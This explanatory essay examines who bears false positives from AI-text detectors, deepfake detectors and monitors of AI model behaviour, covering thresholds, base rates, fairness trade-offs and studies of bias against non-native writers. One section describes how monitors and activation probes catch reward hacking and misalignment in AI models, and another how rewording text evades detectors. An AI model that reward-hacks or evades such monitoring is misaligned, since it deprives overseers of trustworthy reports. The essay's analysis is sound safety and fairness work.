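# Who bears the false positives when tools screen for AI text, deepfakes and deceptive models

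## How screening tools err and what a threshold does

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a text, picture or recording came from an AI system. Teachers run detectors on essays, and some editors run them on manuscripts. AI companies run related programs, called monitors, on their own models' work to look for deception and other misbehaviour. All of these tools sometimes flag something innocent.

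The science blogger Janelle Shane ran passages from her 2019 book through a detector, which reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had generated one of them, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). Shane had written it herself, and the book came out three years before ChatGPT. She was only experimenting, but a student or freelance writer who is wrongly flagged can lose a grade or a job. Whom do these tools wrongly flag, how often, and how much does that depend on a setting somebody chose?

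### From a score to a flag

Most of these tools start by giving each item a score. Jabarian and Imas (2025) describe the usual setup in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of four text detectors. The score s is between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the item is more likely AI-made. Someone picks a threshold τ, and the tool flags every item that scores τ or more.

A flag, then, is a tool's verdict that an item is AI-made, fake or deceptive. It is a false positive if the item is in fact human, genuine or honest. A miss is the opposite error, an item that the tool should have flagged but did not. If "guilty" stands for the items a tool ought to catch and "innocent" for all the others, the rates are:

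- false positive rate (FPR) = share of innocent items with s ≥ τ
- miss rate = share of guilty items with s < τ
- detection rate = share of guilty items with s ≥ τ, or one minus the miss rate

Raising the threshold never increases the FPR, but it never reduces the miss rate either. Jabarian and Imas therefore treat the threshold as a policy choice. They suggest first setting the highest tolerable FPR, say 0.5%, which they call a policy cap, and then adjusting the tool to meet it.

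Could a good enough tool avoid the trade altogether? Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the mathematical reason why it usually cannot. Imagine two lotteries over all possible essays, one for human writers with probabilities P_H(x) and one for AI with probabilities P_A(x). The best conceivable detector knows both lotteries exactly and always names the likelier source. It still errs on essays that either source could have produced. If the two sources are equally common, its average error is

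½ × (1 − TV), where TV = ½ × the sum over all essays x of |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two lotteries are identical and 1 when no essay can come from both. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector gets 5% of essays wrong. A longer text may raise the TV by adding evidence, but a better algorithm reading the same text cannot. Schnell adds that there is no single human lottery, since a mathematician, a schoolchild and a scientist working in a second language write differently. Detectors can therefore make more errors on some groups than on others, as Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 with essays by non-native English writers.

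A detector's score is easy to misread. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of text detectors, describes the score as the probability that a language model wrote the text. Schnell warns that the percentage on a teacher's screen may be something else, such as a percentile or the estimated fraction of sentences that look AI-like. In Jabarian and Imas's results for Pangram, a commercial detector, the threshold that best separated human from AI text was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1.0000 on excerpts from novels. Pangram separated the two groups almost completely, so many other thresholds may have worked about as well and the exact values deserve little weight, but they give no reason to think that a score of 0.5 means even odds.

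Researchers often report a tool's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the tool scores a random item it should flag above a random one it should not. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. But a school acts on flags, and a tool that ranks items well can still have a poorly placed threshold. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test on Kazakh text, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.979. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of the human passages in the training data. It flagged 2.2% of new human passages, about twice the intended rate of false accusations.

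The same test shows that a low FPR alone is little evidence that a detector works. The researchers also adjusted five widely downloaded detectors, trained on English, to a 1% FPR on Kazakh text. None then caught more than 1.3% of the machine passages, and four flagged a larger share of new human passages, between 1.6% and 2.5%.

Even for English text, a threshold set on a benchmark can produce more false positives on the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on benchmark human text and found higher rates on real web pages. Part of the increase may be spurious, because any AI text among the control pages counted as a false positive. Published comparisons can also make a tool look more accurate than it would be in use if they pick its threshold using the test answers, since a school has to choose a threshold before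 it knows who wrote what. *READER* (2026), which introduces a detector that needs no threshold, gave each of 15 rival detectors the threshold that made it most accurate on the test set itself. Jabarian and Imas did much the same in their first set of results.

### How many flags are wrong

The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that a tool will flag an honest writer's work. A teacher looking at a flagged essay instead needs to know the wrong share of flags, which is the share of flagged items that are innocent. That share depends on the base rate, the share of all screened items that are guilty.

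Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays with a tool that has an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. The last column below shows a hypothetical stricter setting, with an FPR of 0.1% and a detection rate of 70%.

| | 10% AI-written | 1% AI-written | 1% AI-written, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| of these, flagged | 900 | 90 | 70 |
| Human essays | 9,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
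| of these, flagged | 90 | 99 | about 10 |
| All flags | 990 | 189 | about 80 |
| Wrong share of flags | 9% | 52% | 12% |

The tool is the same in the first two columns. An honest student has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged in both, and the number of wrongly flagged students is nearly the same. But a teacher who trusts a flag is wrong about one time in eleven in the first column and more than half the time in the second. Raising the threshold spares most of the students who would be wrongly flagged, but lets 20 more AI-written essays through.

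With b for the base rate, f for the FPR and d for the detection rate, the general formula is

wrong share of flags = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d·b]

For the tool in the example, half of all flags are wrong when about 1.1% of essays are AI-written. Schnell does the same calculation for a weaker tool, with an FPR of 5% and a detection rate of 95%. When 1% of essays are AI-written, 495 of its 590 flags are wrong, but the share of wrong flags falls to only 5% when half of all essays are AI-written.

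Institutions rarely know their base rate, and they cannot work it out from the number of flags alone. A university that sees 189 flags in 10,000 essays can infer that about 100 students used AI, provided the FPR is 1%. If the FPR has risen to 1.9%, as happens when a threshold is applied to unfamiliar writing, the university would expect about 189 flags even if no student had used AI.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that false positive rates are higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. If errors were independent, a 1% false positive rate per essay would give an applicant with ten essays a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag. Errors are probably not independent, because one person's essays share a style, so fewer applicants than that would get a false flag, but some of them would get several. The rate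 also depends on what the institution counts as a flag. The detector GPTZero has a "mixed" label between human and AI, and its false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and accepted less confident verdicts.

### Three families of tools

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort text detectors into three groups. The oldest group uses token statistics, which measure how well a language model predicts each word or word fragment. The best-known measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. These detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI text. Zero-shot detectors, the second group, also use a language model's probabilities without training on labelled examples, but they add a comparison. DetectGPT alters the text slightly many times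 and checks whether the original was more probable than the variants, as machine text tends to be. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with a baseline from two language models, which helps with passages where any wording would be hard to predict. Trained classifiers, the third group, learn from large collections of human and AI text. The simplest ones in *Detecting the Machine* use 22 hand-picked features, including sentence length, comma density and repeated word pairs.

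A tool that looks for predictable text can flag human writing, because people write predictable prose too. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's own training data is unusually predictable to that model. That could explain the result for Shane's published book. A classifier can pick up any difference between the two sets of text it was trained on, including differences of style unrelated to who wrote them. Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors at their standard settings on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The FPR ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a token-statistics detector called Log-rank. Log-rank's standard threshold was unfit for these manuscripts, but its FPR does not show whether another threshold could usefully separate human from AI text.

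Deepfake detectors are also mostly trained classifiers. Developers train a neural network to tell genuine pictures, clips or voice recordings from faked ones. Useful traces include the seam where a new face meets the original head, regular patterns that image generators leave in fine texture, and lip movements that do not fit the sound. For a video, the program typically scores single frames or short segments and combines the results. Compression and resizing erase some traces and add others, so a genuine phone video that has passed through several messaging apps may resemble nothing in the training data. Researchers on fake voices often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the FPR equals the miss rate. This is useful for comparing tools, but few users would choose that threshold, because it makes the two rates equal even if a false accusation and a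 miss do very different amounts of harm.

Monitors of model behaviour screen an AI model's answers, its written reasoning or the commands it runs on a computer. One kind is a second language model that reads the record and rates how suspicious it is. Another is the probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. A company can stack several methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists, from the bottom up, activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation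 and a human response. If a later layer clears a false positive from the bottom layer, the error may use only some extra computing. Misses are harder to count, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet measure its monitor's miss rate with confidence on open-ended real traffic.

### The flagged item and the people who pay

A screening tool flags an item, such as an essay, a video or a stretch of an AI model's work. The person harmed by a false positive is not necessarily whoever made the item.

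A false positive from a text detector usually falls on the author. Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York when the detector Turnitin gave one of his essays a score of 100%. Two other detectors rated it human-written. The university put a violation on his record and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding without deciding who had written the essay. By then the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, his mother told Newsday, so much of the burden fell on people no tool had flagged.

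Other authors are harmed in less visible ways. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that she believes she lost a book proposal because her writing sample was flagged, though the client said the decision came down to experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose. Such a flag is hard to dispute. Guidance from the University of Kentucky notes that an AI detector gives only an estimate, without the matching source that a plagiarism checker can point to.

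A false positive on a picture or recording may harm the person shown, even if someone else made and posted the file. If a tool flags a genuine video of an assault as fake, the victim loses evidence.

A monitor's false positive can affect a user whom nobody suspected. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists "blocking safeguards" alongside monitoring among the company's measures. When such a safeguard stops a model during legitimate work, the user has to wait or start again.

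Every flag takes a reviewer's time, whether it is right or wrong. At half an hour each, the 99 false positives in the second column of the table would take about 50 hours to clear. A reviewer who finds that most flags are wrong may also start dismissing flags without checking them, and then the tool's correct flags lose their value too.

Finally, the model itself may bear the harm of a false positive. A developer may restrict or retrain a model because a monitor flagged its behaviour. If that behaviour was harmless, retraining teaches the model to avoid something useful. People disagree about whether a model can be wronged, but its later users get a worse tool either way.

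## Why one threshold gives groups unequal false positive rates

Honest writers get different scores, but the same threshold applies to all of them. If one group's human writing tends to score closer to AI text, the threshold wrongly flags a larger share of that group. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the tool has no information about who the writers are.

### Two groups under one threshold

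Suppose a detector scores human essays from group A, human essays from group B, and AI text. Each set of scores follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 0, 0.5, and 3 respectively. These scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but a threshold works the same way. Group B could be people writing in a second language who rely on common, predictable wording. Controlled tests find this kind of gap between groups for some detectors but not others. The gap assumed here is small, since the two human distributions overlap by about 80%.

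| Threshold | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | AI text flagged | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 93% | 2.4 |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 75% | 3.4 |
| 2.83 | 0.24% | 1.0% | 57% | 4.2 |
| 3.50 | 0.023% | 0.135% | 31% | 5.8 |

(The two middle thresholds round 2.326 and 2.826.)

A university that tests the tool on group A and sets the threshold at 2.33 can truthfully report a false positive rate of 1%, but the rate for honest students in group B is 3.4%. If group B makes up a tenth of the honest students, the overall rate is 1.24%, which looks close to the target, yet group B receives 27% of the false flags.

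Raising the threshold to 2.83 lowers the FPR of both groups. The difference between them shrinks from 2.4 percentage points to about 0.8, but the ratio of B's rate to A's grows from 3.4 to 4.2, so whether the tool becomes more equal depends on which measure is used. The ratio grows because a normal distribution thins out faster and faster away from its mean, so each increase in the threshold removes a larger share of A's remaining false positives than of B's. If the upper tails fell off exponentially instead, B's rate would stay at 1.65 times A's however high the threshold went. Whether the ratio widens in practice therefore has to be checked with real scores.

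Separate thresholds for each group, 2.33 for A and 2.83 for B, give both an FPR of 1%. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that if a decision-maker requires equal FPRs, the most useful policy uses separate thresholds like these. With these two thresholds, the tool would catch 75% of the AI essays that members of A hand in but only 57% of those from B.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes a stricter standard, equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same FPR and the same detection rate. Separate thresholds alone cannot achieve this in the example, because at any given FPR the tool detects more AI text among A's essays than among B's. The paper shows that adding random decisions can equalise the rates. The university could apply the threshold of 2.83 to both groups and also flag about 0.8% of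 A's essays at random. Both groups would then have an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 57%.

Flagging honest students by lottery helps no one in group B, and a university would struggle to defend it. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds gives the institution an incentive to get a tool that works better for the group it serves worst, because that group limits the tool's performance for everybody. A weaker standard, closer to their "equal opportunity", would equalise only the rate that matters to honest writers, the FPR. The university could do this without a lottery, but it would still have to know which group each writer belongs to.

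### A floor under the false positive rate

A better detector might remove the difference between A and B, unless the difference lies in the texts themselves. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives a limit that applies to any detector that sees only one text. It uses the total variation distance (TV), in an equivalent form that compares sets of texts:

TV(G, AI) = the largest value, over all sets S of texts, of |P_AI(S) − P_G(S)|

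where P_AI(S) is the chance that an AI text falls in the set S, and P_G(S) is the chance that a human text from group G does. The set with the largest difference contains every text that the AI is likelier to produce than the group is.

A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set of texts, the ones it flags. The chance that an AI text falls in that set is the detection rate d, and the chance that a text from the group does is the group's FPR, f_G. Their difference cannot exceed the largest difference over all sets, so d − f_G ≤ TV(G, AI), or

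f_G ≥ d − TV(G, AI)

If the distance is 0.6 and the tool catches 80% of AI text, the group's false positive rate is at least 20%. On average, the tool will flag at least 200 of every 1,000 honest essays from that group.

Garland also gives two versions for individual students. Suppose 10% of students each write within a distance of 0.05 of AI text, and a tool has a detection rate of 80%. The average FPR across all students is at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, which is about 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students. If a university promises that no student will face an FPR above 1%, a single student at a distance of 0.05 limits the detection rate to 6%. Garland says these figures are illustrative and that nobody has measured the real ones.

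The mathematics is sound and predates the paper. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) concluded that when a model's writing resembles that of some people, a detector must either flag those people or miss the model's text. The result matters in practice only if some real group's writing is close enough to AI text to raise the floor above zero.

Measured error rates can help answer this, because the same inequality gives TV(G, AI) ≥ d − f_G. Suppose a tool catches 95% of AI text on some assignment and flags 1% of a group's own writing on it. The distance for that group must then be at least 0.94. For any detection rate up to 94%, the floor on the group's false positive rate is therefore zero, and the theory gives no reason to expect false positives. Garland accepts this, calling the bound vacuous for any group whose writing a classifier can easily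 tell from AI text.

A tool with a high FPR on a group may just be a poor tool, so the many false flags that early detectors gave non-native writers do not prove that those writers are close to AI text. Garland uses such findings to argue that a substantial overlap is plausible, but concedes that a classifier's failure is only suggestive. The argument is weaker where Garland treats the distance for a pooled population as a ceiling on the distances of the students who write most like AI. The paper's appendix proves only that the pooled distance cannot exceed the average of the individual distances, so students could be much farther from AI text than the pool is.

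For text that an AI wrote in full, the evidence points to a large distance between human and AI writing. GPTZero and Pangram both had low FPRs on human admissions essays when they used their plain "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* also cites earlier work in which detectors missed little wholly AI-written text. The false positive and miss rates come from different collections, so they cannot simply be subtracted, and a low average FPR could still hide a small group that writes much like an AI. The distance also depends on the task. Garland expects more overlap on a 500-word summary of an assigned article than on a personal reflection, because a summary leaves both the student and the AI less room to vary.

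In the two-group example, the floor does not explain the gap in FPRs at the usual settings. If the scores captured all the relevant information in the texts, the distance from AI text would be 0.87 for A and 0.79 for B. At a detection rate of 75%, the floor is zero for both groups, yet B's FPR is still 3.4 times A's. The floor matters only when the university tries to catch nearly all AI text. At a detection rate of 95%, the floors are 8.4% for A and 16.1% for B, and the actual FPRs are 8.8% and 19.6%. Overlap with AI text makes some false positives unavoidable at high detection rates, but a gap between groups can appear at much lower rates.

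### Whether longer texts help

Two papers from 2023 disagree about whether a longer text always pushes the distance towards 1. If it did, the floor would matter only for short answers.

Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% of AI text at an FPR of 1% requires a distance of at least 0.89 between AI and human text. They expect this distance to shrink as language models improve. As evidence, they estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that the larger versions were closer to human web text. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the model's whole vocabulary into five classes and compared only sequences of classes. Because this simplification can only hide differences, the true distances may be much larger. Where testers find low error rates on today's AI text, those results are also hard to reconcile with a distance that keeps shrinking towards zero.

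Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that longer texts give a detector more evidence. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.1 for a single sentence, the best possible AUROC is about 0.6, barely better than guessing. As the number of independent sentences from the same source grows, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of sentences needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², so halving the distance per sentence quadruples the number needed. In their experiments, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer.

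The number of sentences needed depends on how the sources differ. A coupling argument in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) implies that if the distance between the sources is δ for each of k independent sentences, the combined distance is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k. If δ is 0.1, reaching a combined distance of 0.89 takes at least 21 independent sentences, and possibly far more.

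The dispute is mostly about the assumption of independence. Sadasivan and colleagues object in a later version of their paper that sentences in one document are correlated, and that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues do extend their result to correlated sentences, but they assume that sentences depend on one another only within a topic, not across topics. The text length needed for reliable detection then rises with the strength of the dependence but stays finite. That assumption fits an essay by one person poorly, because the voice is the same throughout. Schnell takes a middle position, that nothing guarantees the error will approach zero as a text gets longer.

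Results are stronger when both possible sources are known. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives tests for deciding which of two language models wrote a text, and both error rates fall exponentially with the text's length. A university's detector lacks one of the two sources because it has no information about how the particular student writes. An admissions office that receives several essays from each applicant is closer to the case that Chakraborty and colleagues consider.

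Longer essays can also widen the gap between the two groups' false positive rates. Suppose the detector averages a score over all the words, and the essays become four times as long. The standard deviation of the average halves, but the differences between the means stay the same. Measured in the new standard deviations, A is at 0, B at 1 and AI text at 6. A threshold that flags 1% of A now flags 9.2% of B, up from 3.4%, because the extra length makes a stylistic difference that has nothing to do with AI easier to detect. Longer essays help group B only if someone raises the threshold. At 3.33, for example, the tool flags 0.04% of A, 1% of B and 99.6% of AI text.

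A fixed threshold can also treat people unequally because they write at different lengths. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) calculates how the FPR of such an averaged score varies with length. If honest writers' average score stayed constant, a threshold with an FPR of 1% on long texts would flag 12% of honest texts a quarter as long, because scores vary more on short texts. For the score that the paper examines, the average itself changes with length, and the long-text threshold has a lower FPR on short texts than on long ones, but it misses more AI text. The paper estimates that a text of 200 tokens (words or word fragments) would have to be about 5.5 times as long for an 80% detection rate at an FPR of 5%.

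### When one group uses AI more

So far the groups have differed in how their honest members write. They may also differ in how often they use AI, which creates a conflict that better detection can reduce but cannot eliminate unless it is perfect.

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both claims can be true. The reason lies in the formula for the wrong share of flags, here called w. Solved for the FPR, with b again for the base rate, it becomes

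f = d × b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w)

In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If w and d are the same for both groups, the formula gives an FPR for Black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result without any threshold. They ask for three things. A score should be an accurate probability within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are guilty. The average score of innocent people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of guilty people. Call these two averages x and y. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a group's average score equals its base rate, so (1 − b)x + b·y = b. Rearranged, this is

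x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b)

The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the tool never errs and the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

At a hypothetical university, AI wrote 5% of history essays and 20% of business essays, and honest students in both departments write like group A. A threshold of 2.33 gives both departments an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 75%. But 20% of the flags in history are wrong, compared with 5% in business. An essay that scores exactly 2.33 has a 39% chance of being AI-written if it comes from history and 75% if it comes from business.

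A reviewer might reasonably want to flag only essays with at least a 75% chance of guilt, which requires a threshold of about 2.85 in history and 2.33 in business. Honest business students then face an FPR of 1%, about four and a half times the 0.22% in history, because of what other business students do. Equalizing the FPR would mean that a flag indicates a different chance of guilt in each subject.

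*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) uses this fact to argue against equal FPRs as a test of fairness. Equalising them always means requiring stronger evidence against members of the group with the higher base rate. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) likewise prefer to treat people with the same probability of guilt alike, whatever their group. They argue that an accurate tool should produce unequal error rates when risks differ between groups.

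*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) gives an example that makes it hard to accept every gap in false positive rate (FPR) that comes from a difference in base rates. Everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending, and everyone in another has a 49% chance. A cutoff at 50% flags everyone in the first group and no one in the second, so the FPRs are 100% and 0%, even though the probabilities are exactly right. The paper proposes a compromise that lets the FPRs differ by at most a chosen multiple of the difference in base rates. With a multiple of 0.2, the 15-point difference in base rates between business and history would justify an FPR gap of up to 3 points.

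None of this justifies the gap between groups A and B. Suppose 10% of essays from each group are AI-written. An essay that scores 2.33 is then 57% likely to be AI-written if it comes from A, but only 32% likely if it comes from B. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results do not apply. The tool flags B's members on weaker evidence, which is unfair both by Corbett-Davies and Goel's standard and by the standard of equal FPRs.

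### What a false accusation should cost

How likely should guilt be before a tool flags someone? Let p be the probability of guilt, c(false positive) the cost of flagging an innocent item and c(miss) the cost of letting a guilty one through. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c(false positive), and not flagging has an expected cost of p × c(miss). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > c(false positive) / (c(false positive) + c(miss))

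Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a more general version of the rule that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. If the two errors are equally bad, the rule is to flag whatever is more likely guilty than not. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss, the probability of guilt must exceed 90%.

The cutoff depends heavily on whose harm is counted. Suppose a false positive does a university one unit of harm in staff time, a miss does it four units, and a false accusation does the student another 35. A university that considers only harm to itself will flag an essay once the probability that AI wrote it reaches 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Counting the student's harm raises the cutoff to 36/(36 + 4), or 90%. The table applies both rules to 9,000 honest essays from group A and 1,000 AI-written ones.

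| | University counts only its own costs | University also counts the student's |
|---|---|---|
| Probability needed for a flag | 20% | 90% |
| Threshold on the score | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Honest essays flagged | 345 | 14 |
| AI-written essays missed | 109 | 486 |
| Cost to the university | 780 | 1,960 |
| Cost to wrongly accused students | 12,100 | 480 |

The lower threshold reduces the university's losses by about 1,200 units but increases the harm to honest students by more than 11,000. The university judged its own interests correctly, but it chose the wrong threshold because it left out most of the harm. A teacher who dreads confrontations and loses nothing when a student cheats may make the opposite error and set the threshold too high.

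The rule doesn't set the weights, and people choose very different ones. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Those weights put the cutoff roughly between 6% and 28%. The classic weighting for punishment treats false positives as worse than misses. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 10/11, or 91%.

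Blackstone's ratio compares harms, so it does not predict how many guilty people will escape. For group A, with a base rate of 10%, the 91% cutoff corresponds to a threshold of 3.0, at which the tool misses about 41 AI-written essays for every honest one it flags. For group B, the same weights and base rate give a threshold of 3.55. The FPRs are then almost equal, at 0.13% for A and 0.11% for B, but the tool catches only 29% of B's AI-written essays, compared with 50% of A's. The university would have to accept that AI use is harder to prove in group B.

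The 10-to-1 weight need not be the same for everyone, since Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the harm from an error may vary between people and groups, which could justify different thresholds. A student who would lose a visa over a misconduct finding has more at stake than one who would repeat an assignment. Some people would also reject the weighing itself because they think no number of caught cheats can offset the wrong of knowingly punishing an innocent student. Someone also has to decide what may count as evidence in p, such as the rate of AI use in a student's department. A high rate makes each flag there more likely to be right, but an honest student in that department did nothing to raise that rate.

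## Controlled tests of AI-text detectors on non-native and other writers

In a controlled test, researchers give detectors texts whose origin they know and count the errors. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of this kind, from Stanford University. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People had written all of the essays, so every flag was a false positive.

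On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays (61.22% in the preprint, 61.3% in Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023)) and 5% of the essays by American eighth-graders. Each essay received seven verdicts, so there were about 390 false flags out of 637 verdicts on the TOEFL essays and 32 out of 616 on the American ones.

At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays (97.8%), and all seven flagged 18 of them (19.8%). If the detectors had erred independently, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most, so their errors were concentrated on the same people. A teacher who checks a suspicious essay with a second detector therefore gets less new evidence than it seems, because whatever caused the first detector's error may well cause the same error in the second.

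### Why plain wording drew flags

Liang and colleagues suspected that the detectors were reacting to low perplexity. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Optics & Photonics News that common English words lower an essay's perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73.

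That is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the wording. When they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, perplexity rose and the average share of essays flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the words in the eighth-graders' essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

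The first rewriting test is more convincing than the second. ChatGPT had revised the TOEFL essays, so a tool that recognised AI wording should have flagged more of them, but the detectors flagged far fewer. ChatGPT had also revised the text in the second test, so some of the new flags may have been correct reactions to AI wording. Neither test isolates perplexity, since asking for better words can also change grammar and sentence structure. But together they make it hard to argue that the detectors were responding to who wrote the essays.

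Liang and colleagues also looked for lower perplexity among professional writers, using 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before the release of ChatGPT. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, with a p-value of 0.035. This evidence is weaker, partly because the researchers didn't test how many of the abstracts a detector would flag. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026), a dissertation that includes the same study, also describes the tests as one-sided, meaning they looked for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

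The same weakness let AI text through. The detectors at first flagged up to 100% of 31 college admissions essays written by ChatGPT. After ChatGPT was told in one sentence to revise them in more literary language, no detector flagged more than 13%. For scientific abstracts, the highest detection rate fell from 68% to 28% after a similar request for technical language. These tools were therefore more likely to flag an honest student with a limited vocabulary than a cheat who asked ChatGPT for such a revision.

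### How far the result reaches

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, but chance cannot explain the result. With 91 essays, a measured rate of 61% could be off by about ten percentage points either way, far less than the 56-point gap.

The comparison group is a bigger problem. TOEFL candidates are mostly adults or older teenagers arguing a set question for a language exam. The American eighth-graders were about 13 or 14 and answered different questions, and their essays came from a 2012 competition on automated grading. Children's misspellings and odd phrasing are hard for a language model to predict, which may have made detectors less likely to flag the eighth-graders' essays. The gap therefore can't be attributed to language background alone, because age and task also differed. A fairer comparison would use native and non-native writers of the same age answering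 the same question.

The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and Times Higher Education describes their writers as Chinese students. People who post essays on a forum are not a random sample of TOEFL candidates, and some may have been practising memorised phrases. The test also provides no direct evidence about speakers of other first languages, such as Arabic or Spanish. All the essays were short, which gives a detector little evidence to assess.

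In Liang's study, the researchers used seven detectors on March 15, 2023: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, OpenAI, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. Most of them relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Several of these companies have since replaced their detectors, so a product may now work differently under the same name.

The researchers had no AI-written answers to the TOEFL questions, so their data cannot show whether a higher threshold would have made the 2023 tools usable. In a rough calculation that assumes the bell curves of the earlier two-group example, false positive rates of 5% and 61% put the two human groups 1.9 standard deviations apart, nearly four times the distance in that example. A threshold that flagged 1% of the TOEFL writers would then catch only about 11% of AI text.

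Liang and colleagues strongly cautioned against using detectors in education, particularly on the work of non-native speakers. Their results support this advice for the seven tools they tested. Whether it applies to every detector depends on whether the bias against non-native speakers is inherent in detection or came from how those tools worked. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) opposes the use of detectors, but found too little evidence at the time to say that AI detectors in general have this bias. It noted that the bias would not be surprising in tools that rely on perplexity, and that several detectors had flagged the Constitution of the United States.

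### Replies from a test maker and from vendors

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, built its own detectors. Yang Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, reports that they identified essays ChatGPT wrote for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, with close to 100% accuracy. The team's paper, *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), also compared native and non-native English speakers and found no evidence of bias against the non-native group.

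The detectors combined perplexity with linguistic features from ETS's essay-scoring software. So a detector can use perplexity without producing a gap between native and non-native writers, provided it also uses other evidence and is trained on suitable examples. The result addresses the weakness in the Stanford comparison, because the native and non-native writers took the same exam.

But an exam is about the easiest place to detect AI text. The questions and time limit are fixed, candidates write under supervision, and the test maker has many genuine answers from both groups. ETS could train its detectors on the same kind of essay they would later classify, whereas a university's detector has to handle lab reports, reflections and history essays on questions its developers have never seen. ETS also has a commercial interest in showing that it can protect its exams fairly.

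Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, tested its own product on larger collections of longer texts and reported no such bias, according to *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*. Those results don't show whether the detector is biased when students submit only a couple of paragraphs.

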